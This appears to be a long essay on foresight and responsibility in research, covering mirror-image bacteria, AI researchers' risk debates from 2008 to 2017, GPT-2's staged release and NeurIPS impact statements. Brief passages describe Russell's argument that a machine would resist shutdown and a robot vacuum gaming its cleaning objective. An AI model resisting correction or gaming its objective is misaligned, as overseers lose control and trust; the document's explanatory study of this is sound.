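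Her best-known example is a child trapped in a cave. Even if rescuers thought they were very unlikely to find the child alive, most people would be horrified if they stayed at home to save money. King and colleagues reply that if several children are missing in different caves and there are too few rescuers, the teams should first go where they are most likely to succeed.

That reply assumes one child in each cave. Suppose one cave holds a single child with a 90 per cent chance of rescue, and another holds ten children with a 20 per cent chance that all of them can be rescued. Going to the second cave saves two children on average, and going to the first saves fewer than one. So the probability matters, as the critics say, but it doesn't by itself decide which cave should come first.

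Roache also used bacteria that resist every antibiotic as an example of a future problem worth working on early. King and colleagues answer that resistant bacteria were already killing people, and that research on alternatives would have helped those people too. Their point is useful for deciding where to start, because the same work can often address both a present problem and a speculative one. But they concede that Roache is right in principle, since people would have had good reason to prepare for resistance even if it had not yet hurt anybody.

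They make a more awkward objection to her main argument. Someone would apparently have to examine every unlikely future to find out which ones deserve attention, and there is no end to them. In practice a first look can be very quick, just as a nurse in an emergency department can decide who needs a full examination without giving one to everyone.

Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, argues that the more someone has to imagine about a technology, the less their conclusions can support practical advice. For example, we may learn something about surgeons' duties by asking whether they would have a duty to take a perfectly safe pill that cures tiredness. But a medical college can't use the answer to decide what to recommend about modafinil, a real drug with side effects that vary from person to person.

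### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the cheaper training method could contribute to a serious accident, but only if five things happen. Each is 70 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. The figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Chance that it and all earlier ones hold |
|---|---|
| The method works on full-size models | 70% |
| Companies use it to automate most of their AI research | 49% |
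| Their models improve faster than they can test them | 34% |
| A company releases a model with a dangerous flaw | 24% |
| The flaw causes a serious accident | 17% |

Someone who hears this as a story may agree at every step that the next event will probably happen, and wrongly conclude that the accident will probably happen too. The calculation illustrates Nordmann's point. But a 17 per cent chance of an accident is still about the chance of rolling a six with one die, and few people would board an aeroplane that was this likely to crash.

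The result also depends heavily on the guesses. With 90 per cent at each step it would be 59 per cent, and with 50 per cent it would be 3 per cent. In surveys, AI researchers disagree at least that widely about the risks of AI. Splitting an event into many steps can also make almost anything look unlikely if other routes to it are forgotten. If three independent routes each had a 17 per cent chance of leading to such an accident, the chance of at least one would be about 42 per cent.

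Whether to prepare depends on the probability of the accident, the damage it would do, and the cost and effectiveness of the preparation. Suppose the accident would do $1 billion of damage, and a funder could spend $2 million now on safety tests that would prevent one in twenty such accidents. At a probability of 17 per cent, the expected damage is $170 million. The tests would prevent a twentieth of that, or $8.5 million, so they are worth buying. They would not be worth buying if the accident would do only $100 million of damage, because the benefit would fall to $850,000. They would also not be worth buying if they prevented only one accident in a hundred, because the benefit would then be $1.7 million.

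The funder might also wait. In a year the team will know whether the method works on full-size models, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it won't, in which case nobody needs the tests. Waiting therefore saves 30 per cent of $2 million, or $600,000, on average. If the tests would be just as useful a year later, the funder should wait. But if the delay would reduce their benefit by more than about 7 per cent, the loss would outweigh the saving. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because waiting gives the funder better information but less control.

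Courts have used similar reasoning about negligence. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the loss multiplied by its probability. For a researcher, the least burdensome precaution is to spend a few days thinking and asking colleagues, and even a small chance of serious harm justifies that. Abandoning a whole field is a far greater burden and needs much better evidence. Joy's critics were mostly arguing against abandoning fields, and their arguments have little force against spending a few days considering the risks.

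### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can also badly mislead people. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight expected deaths, which is a reason for some care. But some philosophers also count the people who would never be born. If there could be ten million billion of them, the same chance amounts to ten million expected lives lost, and preventing it would come before almost any present problem. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a trillion by thinking about it, so this method favors whoever describes the largest catastrophe.

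More accused Joy of reasoning in this way, and compared his argument to Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of eternal damnation makes it prudent to believe in God. The comparison is unfair, because Joy did not think the chance of human extinction was tiny. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30 per cent or more. Someone who doubts Leslie's estimate disagrees with Joy about the evidence.

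The comparison fits one of Roache's examples better. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. As King and colleagues object, a lawsuit proves only that the people who brought it were afraid. They add that if any chance of catastrophe were enough to forbid an activity, chemists could never make a new compound, because it might conceivably destroy the ozone layer.

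Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the earth and the moon for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces, and both are still here. This was a better answer than saying that the chance of disaster was small. As in the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, scientists looked at how the disaster would have to happen and found a reason why it wouldn't.

Ignoring every probability below some fixed line doesn't work either. A one-in-a-million risk may seem negligible to a laboratory that runs an experiment once, but if laboratories around the world run it a million times, an accident becomes more likely than not. A better test is whether any evidence favours the danger over its opposite. Someone can always imagine that publishing a paper will lead to the end of the world, but the same paper could just as conceivably lead to the discovery that prevents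 it. If nobody can say why one outcome is more likely, neither helps decide whether to publish. A danger deserves a proper investigation when it has a known mechanism and people are already working on the steps, even if it will probably never happen.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror-image bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form, and a few biologists hoped eventually to build an entire bacterium from such mirror-image molecules. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror-image cell but stopped after studying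 the risks.

Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror-image bacterium until it had multiplied out of control. The viruses and many of the predators that limit ordinary bacteria would probably not attack it either. It might not starve, even though most food has the wrong handedness for it, because some nutrients have no handedness and ordinary bacteria can live on them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror-image bacteria, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not real.

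The scientists thought that building a mirror-image bacterium would take at least ten years and a great deal of money. By the standards of Collingridge's dilemma, this was an unusually good time to act. No company was selling mirror-image bacteria, and few people's careers depended on making them. The scientists also knew a lot about the harm in advance because they could reason from how immune systems, viruses and bacteria work now. They asked for something closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's version. They wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue, since the body breaks these molecules down slowly, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs.

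Scientists found it harder to decide where the permitted research should end. In February 2025 they discussed mirror life at Asilomar, during a meeting to mark fifty years since the conference on recombinant DNA. Further conferences followed at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. Much of the disagreement concerned the mirror-image ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror-image one could make drugs cheaply. It would also be a large step towards a living mirror-image cell. Some researchers wanted to stop before that step, and others thought that restrictions on it would sacrifice real medicines to prevent a distant danger. Nordmann and Roache had disagreed in much the same way.

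In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror-image cells, but it has no power to impose one. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats it considered when it moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, and complained that the international community still had no plan for dealing with it. Restraint was still voluntary, as it had been for the biologists of 1974, who asked colleagues to put off experiments that several laboratories could already do. Adamala and the others were instead asking people not to begin work that would take a decade.

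## AI researchers' first meetings on long-term outcomes, 2008 to 2017

AI researchers also tried to discuss the dangers of a technology before anyone could build it. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened a panel on AI's long-term future, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, most of them senior AI researchers. They included Andrew Ng of Stanford and Oren Etzioni, who with Daniel Weld had written the 1994 "call to arms" about safe software agents.

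The panel split into three groups. One considered the pace of AI and the fear that people would lose control of it, the second nearer-term problems, and the third ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, the members met for three days at Asilomar in February 2009.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group on control wanted to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, but the report doesn't include those reasons. The physicists who dismissed the danger of igniting the atmosphere had shared their assumptions and a calculation, at least with colleagues who had security clearance, while the AI panel offered nothing similar. The panel did recommend more research on understanding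 and verifying what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was.

The chairs had chosen Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975, but they said the resemblance was limited. The biologists had suddenly gained the ability to alter genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress disappointing.

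The panel was more perceptive about nearer problems, two of which have since become practical concerns. It warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to write more capable malware and study their victims, and it asked what would happen when machines appeared to care about people without having feelings.

In his 2015 talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled the panel's mood as "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside AI, and members found them alarmist. This matters for judging negligence, because a young researcher in 2009 could point to 25 respected colleagues who had considered the matter and weren't worried. The panel members had less excuse for leaving out their reasons.

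In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) describes the panel as the origin of a Stanford project to examine AI's effects on society over the next century.

### What if we succeed?

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig of Google. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), the book gave a paragraph or two each to unemployment and four other risks, and three and a half pages to the possibility that the success of AI would mean the end of the human race. About 1,200 universities used the book, so many students had the chance to read about the problem.

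In 2013 Russell put the question to his colleagues at one of the field's main international conferences. His slides, *The Future of AI*, began by asking why people were doing AI at all. They wanted to create intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and they believed they could succeed. He then asked, "What if we do succeed?" He thought success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. (One slide quoted Good on the last invention, without his condition that the machine be docile.)

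Russell developed the argument over the following years. Like Wiener, he thought that people could not state their purposes completely and correctly, and that a sufficiently capable machine pursuing the wrong purpose would resist correction. It would resist even without a survival instinct, because it couldn't achieve its goal if someone switched it off. Many colleagues replied that nobody would ever build such a machine. In 2016 the first report from Horvitz's hundred-year study said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

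In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell compared AI researchers who predict their own field's failure to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Researchers who raise money and recruit students by promising to make machines more intelligent can't also argue that everyone is safe because the work will fail. "We cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity," he wrote.

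This is a strong argument against the field as a whole, and against companies whose stated goal is human-level AI. It is weaker against an individual who only wants a better speech recogniser and thinks human-level AI is centuries away, because that person is betting on everyone else's failure rather than their own.

Russell liked to support the argument with a story about Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of the time, who in September 1933 dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is slightly unfair, because physicists needed more than five years to find a nucleus that would sustain one. Some AI experts, such as Herbert Simon, have also been wrong by being too optimistic. But a confident prediction of failure needs evidence as much as one of success does, and the hundred-year study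 gave none.

### From Bostrom's book to the open letters

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which examined how machines might surpass people and why controlling them would be hard. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. He also argued that people might get no second chance to correct a machine's goals, so he wanted research on control to begin long before anyone needed the results.

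As Bostrom said in the book, the argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two people who shared his concern replied to critics that they didn't think human-level AI was likely to arrive within two decades, and that their estimates were later than those of most AI scientists. They wanted to start early because they expected the safety work to take several decades, which is more time than there will be if the 2026 forecasts are roughly right.

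Meanwhile, researchers' opinions were changing for technical reasons. Selman told colleagues in 2015 that the main one was that machine perception had finally begun to work. Neural networks, which learn from examples, had become much better at recognising objects in photographs since 2012.

He said this in Puerto Rico in January 2015, at a meeting organised by the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with large risks from technology. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a programme on economics, law, the route to human-level AI, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". The organisers excluded journalists and forbade anyone to repeat what others had said without permission, so that people could speak freely. Those attending included Bostrom, Russell, Elon Musk, all three founders of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever of Google.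 Most of the outsiders who were worried about AI had probably never spent three days with the people building it.

An open letter followed within days. The version in the society's magazine, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), says that AI research had so far focused on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". It calls for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and sums up this aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

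Russell was the first to sign the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed by the president of AAAI and then by Horvitz and Selman. Other signatories included the founders of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking, Musk, Etzioni, and the three researchers most closely associated with neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press, and the document now has more than 11,000 signatories.

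So many people could agree to the letter partly because signing it didn't require them to stop a project, delay a paper or examine the likely effects of their own work. Hinton, who signed it, admitted later that year that he kept working partly because the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

The attached agenda was more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the technical work into four parts:

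- Verification is proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity is making sure that those requirements are the right ones. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible may empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again, when its owner wanted a clean floor.
- Security is preventing other people from manipulating the system.
- Control is keeping the ability to correct a system after it has started running.

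The agenda explains why verification alone can't guarantee good behaviour. A proof shows that a system will meet certain requirements if certain assumptions about the world are true. But the assumptions may be false, or the requirements may leave out something people care about, and nobody can prove that formal requirements capture everything people want.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified research on far more capable systems by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their homes even if they think a fire is unlikely, and by the same reasoning a field can spend a modest amount preparing for such systems even if it thinks it is unlikely to succeed in building them. The comparison supports a small research programme but gives little guidance on how to proceed if the risk turns out to be large.

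Every frontier lab now worries about two of the agenda's topics, validity and control. The agenda also included the hope of proving systems safe by reasoning from the properties of their parts, but researchers have made little progress on this with modern AI. A modern language model consists of billions of numbers set during training, so developers mostly have to test it and watch what it does.

The meeting also encouraged people to build AI, and by the end of 2015 researchers who had discussed the dangers of advanced AI in January were competing to develop it. Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research, and in December he and Sutskever helped found OpenAI, whose declared purpose was to develop advanced AI for the benefit of everyone.

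### The letter on autonomous weapons

Russell had also begun to advocate banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Time magazine traces this to an email he received from Human Rights Watch in 2013. In July 2015 he and other researchers released a second open letter, asking for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Hawking, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed it, along with several thousand AI and robotics researchers.

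The letter compared its signatories to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Unlike Wiener, who had refused to share his paper with a missile engineer, the signatories asked governments to act and didn't commit to withholding anything themselves. They forecast that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, which was about right. By the mid-2020s both sides in the war in Ukraine were using drones that could steer themselves to a target after losing contact with the operator.

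### Overpopulation on Mars

By early 2015 Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. That February he told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might colonise Mars in hundreds of years and suffer terribly from pollution there, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He thought an evil AI might likewise be hundreds or thousands of years away. According to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016), he repeated the comparison in March 2016. Both times he said unemployment was the more serious worry.

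Ng had evidence for his view. Researchers had trained translation programs on nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the programs still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He may have been right, but one of the most important of these came only two years later, in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer. They first tested it on translation, and nearly all of today's leading language models are based on it.

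Russell replied that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the earth in fifty years, nobody would wait forty-nine years to prepare. He also objected that no one was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

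Ng's strongest argument was that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Researchers have no duty to spend years on a question when the work can't yet produce results, and the systems of 2015 were so unlike those of 2026 that some early safety research proved to be of little use. But the agenda had listed problems that people could study on existing machines, and the boat-racing program of 2016 soon provided another. By 2026, AI companies had automated so much of their own research that Ng's time scale looked too long.

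### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought journalists were giving the public a false idea of expert opinion. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long records of important work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the wording, which began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The question was, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, answered.

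| Answer | Years it covers | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | to 2026 | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 2026 to 2041 | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | after 2041 | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | – | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey hadn't asked about threats, and that Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and was very worried. They argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change, and that the same figures could have supported a headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

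Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey that Bostrom had helped to run among the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. That survey did include the relevant question, but only 29 of the 100 replied, so it is weak evidence about the field. Neither survey showed that most experts were calm or that most were alarmed.

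Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that people should assess the risk using data. He was less dismissive than his headlines suggested. *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) quotes him as saying that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He had good reason to doubt that it was close, because his institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an American eighth-grade science exam, and no entry scored above 60 per cent.

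That evidence soon went out of date. The institute's own program scored above 90 per cent on similar questions in 2019. The poll's forecasts have held up better so far. Its first ten years ended in March 2026, and nobody had built a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. But the next period, which only six people chose, has now begun, and many forecasters expect superintelligence within it. The view of the 20 who answered "never" has lost most of its support. Russell (2024), in *AI*, told an audience of safety researchers that almost no one still thought it impossible for AI to exceed human abilities.

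### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another meeting, at Asilomar. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organisers collected existing proposals for managing AI, reduced them to a list, and revised it after surveying participants in advance. Small groups then argued over the wording, and everyone voted. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

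Many of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are ideals that few people would oppose, such as respect for privacy and human dignity. Others bear directly on researchers. One says that those who design and build advanced AI have "a responsibility and opportunity to shape" its moral implications, which Bridgman would have rejected. The document also says that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that planning for catastrophic risks must be in proportion to their expected impact, and that systems that improve themselves must be under "strict safety and control measures". Hassabis, Sutskever, Musk and Hawking were among the thousands who signed.

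Some signed with reservations. Weld agreed that people shouldn't assume an upper limit on what AI could do, but the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was about to arrive. He worried much more about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI to kill people.

The principles were not binding and included no deadlines or tests. They also didn't specify who would check compliance. A signatory could break most of them without anyone being able to prove it, but several are specific enough to compare with what happened later.

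Signatories did least well at avoiding a race. In March 2023 the institute asked all AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and none of the leading labs did. Musk signed that letter too, then announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. By 2026 employees were petitioning the American government to help control the pace, which suggests that the companies had not managed to control it by cooperating.

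The companies have partly followed the principle on self-improvement. Anthropic let METR examine its progress, but it wrote its own threshold for dramatic acceleration and kept key evidence from the public, an arrangement few people would call strict. Another principle is that it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm, but researchers often still can't explain why a large model did what it did.

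The principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons depended mostly on governments. The Future of Life Institute reported in September 2026 that ministers and United Nations officials were still urging states to start negotiating a treaty, more than eleven years after the researchers' letter.

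## Impact statements and ethics review, 2018 to 2026

Nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories of the Asilomar principles followed them. But several researchers review each paper before a conference accepts it, and in March 2018 twelve computer scientists proposed that these reviewers require authors to write about the harm their work might do.

Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained in *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), the archived text of the proposal, that computing researchers advertised the benefits of their work and ignored its negative impacts. They compared this to doctors writing about what a treatment cures but never about its side effects. They wanted reviewers to require every paper and grant proposal to discuss "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", with evidence for each. As a first test of which impacts were reasonable to include, they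 suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

One example is a device that lets disabled people do something alone that they used to need help with. Its inventor would have to mention that helpers might lose their jobs and that some users might miss the company. The inventor could then suggest remedies, such as a way for users to talk to people remotely.

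Hecht and colleagues wanted grant reviewers to be very critical of projects that would do more harm than good, because taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for research that hurts them. If the work was already finished, though, they thought conferences should publish it. Universities would then hold a pattern of choosing harmful projects against researchers in hiring and promotion, much as they do plagiarism. This would have been a much heavier penalty than any that conferences later adopted.

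They expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology, and replied, as Douglas had, that researchers already predict the good uses whenever they apply for funding. They also expected some authors to paste in stock phrases, but thought even this would be better than saying nothing.

### GPT-2

Hecht and colleagues wanted researchers to disclose possible harms and still publish their work. In February 2019 OpenAI tried withholding work instead. It had trained a language model, GPT-2, on text from eight million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening with a few paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write false news stories, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive and fake posts, and send fraudulent emails. It published a paper about the model and released a version about one-twelfth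 the size, but kept back the full model, the training text and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it might turn out to be a mistake.

Many researchers objected. Some accused OpenAI of using fear as publicity. Others said that academics couldn't check OpenAI's results or study defences without the model, while anyone with enough money could build a copy, since GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published. Defenders replied that AI researchers would sooner or later make something too dangerous to post online, and that they should practise on a model that was probably harmless.

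The critics were right that others could copy GPT-2. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions in stages as outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. It released the full model in November, saying that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

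OpenAI's fears now seem justified for later language models, though not for GPT-2. GPT-2 tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, and there is little sign that it did much harm. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained an equivalent in a day for $672. But people have since used GPT-2's successors for everything on OpenAI's list, and OpenAI now publishes reports about propagandists and scammers it has caught using ChatGPT. The early warning had a drawback, because opponents of withholding models still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm.

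The delay in releasing GPT-2 did not restrict the research behind it. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large, and offered it only through a service on its own computers, which it soon charged for. OpenAI said this would let it cut off anyone who misused the model, and that it needed the income. Since then, outsiders have found it hard to tell whether a company is keeping a model to itself out of caution or to make money.

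### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS became the first large AI conference to require something like what Hecht had proposed. Every submitted paper had to include a section on its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and "future societal consequences", good and bad. The section didn't count towards the page limit. If the work was very theoretical, authors could write that the question did not apply.

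The organisers gave little other guidance, and some of it was confusing. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the organisers promised not to reject any paper solely because of its impact statement, but also warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

If reviewers raised ethical concerns about a paper that had strong technical reviews, the organisers passed it to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that 13 of more than 9,000 submissions reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data.

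Prunkl and colleagues saw a weakness in the timing of the NeurIPS statements. Authors wrote them after the research was over, so at most they could change the paper, withdraw some data or decide not to publish. A university ethics board, by contrast, reviews an experiment on people before it begins, and a funder reads a proposal before paying for it. If the team with the cheaper way to train AI models had first thought about consequences when writing its statement, it would already have spent a year on the method.

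The same paper sets out what the rule might achieve. Researchers know the limits of their own methods better than anyone, so they might spot dangers early enough for lawmakers to prepare. They might also change direction, or other people might start work on a remedy. Over time, the habit of thinking about consequences might lead a generation of researchers to choose their projects differently. Anyone who read many statements together could also see where the field agreed about risks and where it needed more debate.

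Prunkl and colleagues were at least as worried about the rule's risks. Authors might write vague or biased statements, and readers might feel safer than they should. Researchers who resented writing the statements might come to resent ethics in general. They might conclude that ethics is a formality to complete at the end of a project, or that one engineer can foresee a technology's effects on society in a few paragraphs. The rule might also polarise the field along political or institutional lines, or divide researchers who had help with such questions from those who didn't.

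In 2015, reviewers for a computer networking conference had no agreed standard for judging the ethics of a paper about internet censorship. To find out which websites governments were blocking, the researchers had made the browsers of thousands of people around the world try to open them, without asking those people. The reviewers argued for a long time, then published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. In 2020, AI researchers had even less agreement about how far into the future an author should look.

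### What the authors wrote

NeurIPS published the statements with the papers, so other researchers could find out which of these hopes and fears came true. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the 2020 conference. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. In 185 papers, about 10 per cent, the researchers effectively opted out. Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement over 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to decide. Three quarters of the theory papers still attempted a statement, although the organisers had told researchers they could opt out if their work was very theoretical.

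Ashurst and colleagues compared the discussion of good and bad effects by counting words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" outnumbered those of "limitation" by about two to one. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. The counts suggest that authors wrote more about benefits than harms, but by a smaller margin than one would expect from Hecht and colleagues' complaints.

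OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. Some of the paper's contributors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis, which covered misuse, bias and energy use. The analysis was serious, and much of it has held up well. But the paper's largest effect was probably to convince other companies that making models bigger would make them much more capable. The statement didn't discuss where a race to build bigger models might lead.

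Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted passages into themes. They stopped when new statements added no new themes, then counted how many statements mentioned each theme.

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Use on a wider range of problems | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
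| Ability to understand how a system works | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6% |
| Fake news and other media | 6% |
| Access for more people | 6% |

The most common theme, efficiency, is also the main selling point of the cheaper training method. Authors usually treated efficiency as a benefit, and some didn't say who would benefit. A few considered the consequences more fully. One team, which had made neural networks cheaper to run on small devices, wrote that this could worsen "privacy breaching and heavy surveillance" because more people would be able to afford them. The team with the cheaper training method ought to consider whether its work could have similar effects.

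Others saw nothing to worry about. One statement said that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research", and another argued that its method merely improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology. That argument applies to most papers, because most research consists of small improvements. A reviewer who reads one paper at a time will nearly always find it reasonable, even if thousands of small improvements add up to a very large change.

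Automated AI research and loss of control over AI don't appear among the themes, though some authors may have mentioned them, since a topic had to come up in several statements to count as a theme. Only 31 of the 300 statements discussed when an effect might happen, and these were rarely more precise than "immediate" or "long-term", which is too vague to help anyone prepare.

Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest, citing Douglas, that impact statements could reduce negligence by making authors consider the risks, and recklessness by making them propose remedies. The first part is plausible, but the second depends on someone carrying out the remedies. About a quarter of the statements indicated who should act, sometimes naming the authors themselves but often companies, policymakers or whoever used the method. An author who writes that a method could cause serious harm, then publishes without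 doing anything about it, can't claim not to have noticed the risk. If the risk was unreasonable, that author has been reckless rather than negligent.

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers online, about three quarters of whom had submitted papers to the conference. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and 84 per cent wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three quarters thought it had played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent likened writing the statement to writing fiction.

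The sample is small and self-selected, so these percentages may not hold for the whole conference. Respondents disagreed about the exercise, but were less polarised than Prunkl and colleagues had feared. Some valued it because it forced them to think, while 56 per cent disliked the "broader impact" framing. Asked what would have helped, 92 per cent wanted examples of good statements. One respondent predicted that statements would become a formality once people could copy from previous years.

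### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The organisers of the 2021 conference said the authors they had consulted wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced the section with a checklist on good research practice, which included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society.

The checklist is still compulsory. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they don't need a section on broader impacts but should still consider possible harms, which they can discuss anywhere in the paper. Any discussion in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit, which leaves less room for results. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of the checklist questions is typically no reason to reject a paper.

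*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, has a "No" beside the checklist question on impacts, with the explanation that the introduction mentions a benefit and "We did not address any negative societal impacts." This may be sensible for a paper on statistical tests. The organisers have a good reason to accept such answers, because authors would learn to hide gaps if they were punished for admitting them. But authors who lose nothing by answering "No" also have little reason to spend much time thinking about impacts.

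NeurIPS still has ethics reviewers. According to a call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026), they mainly see papers that ordinary reviewers have flagged, and they advise on risks and remedies but don't decide whether to accept a paper. The organisers can reject a paper for gross violations of the conference's code of ethics. When they have done so, they have given the authors guidance and invited them to try again.

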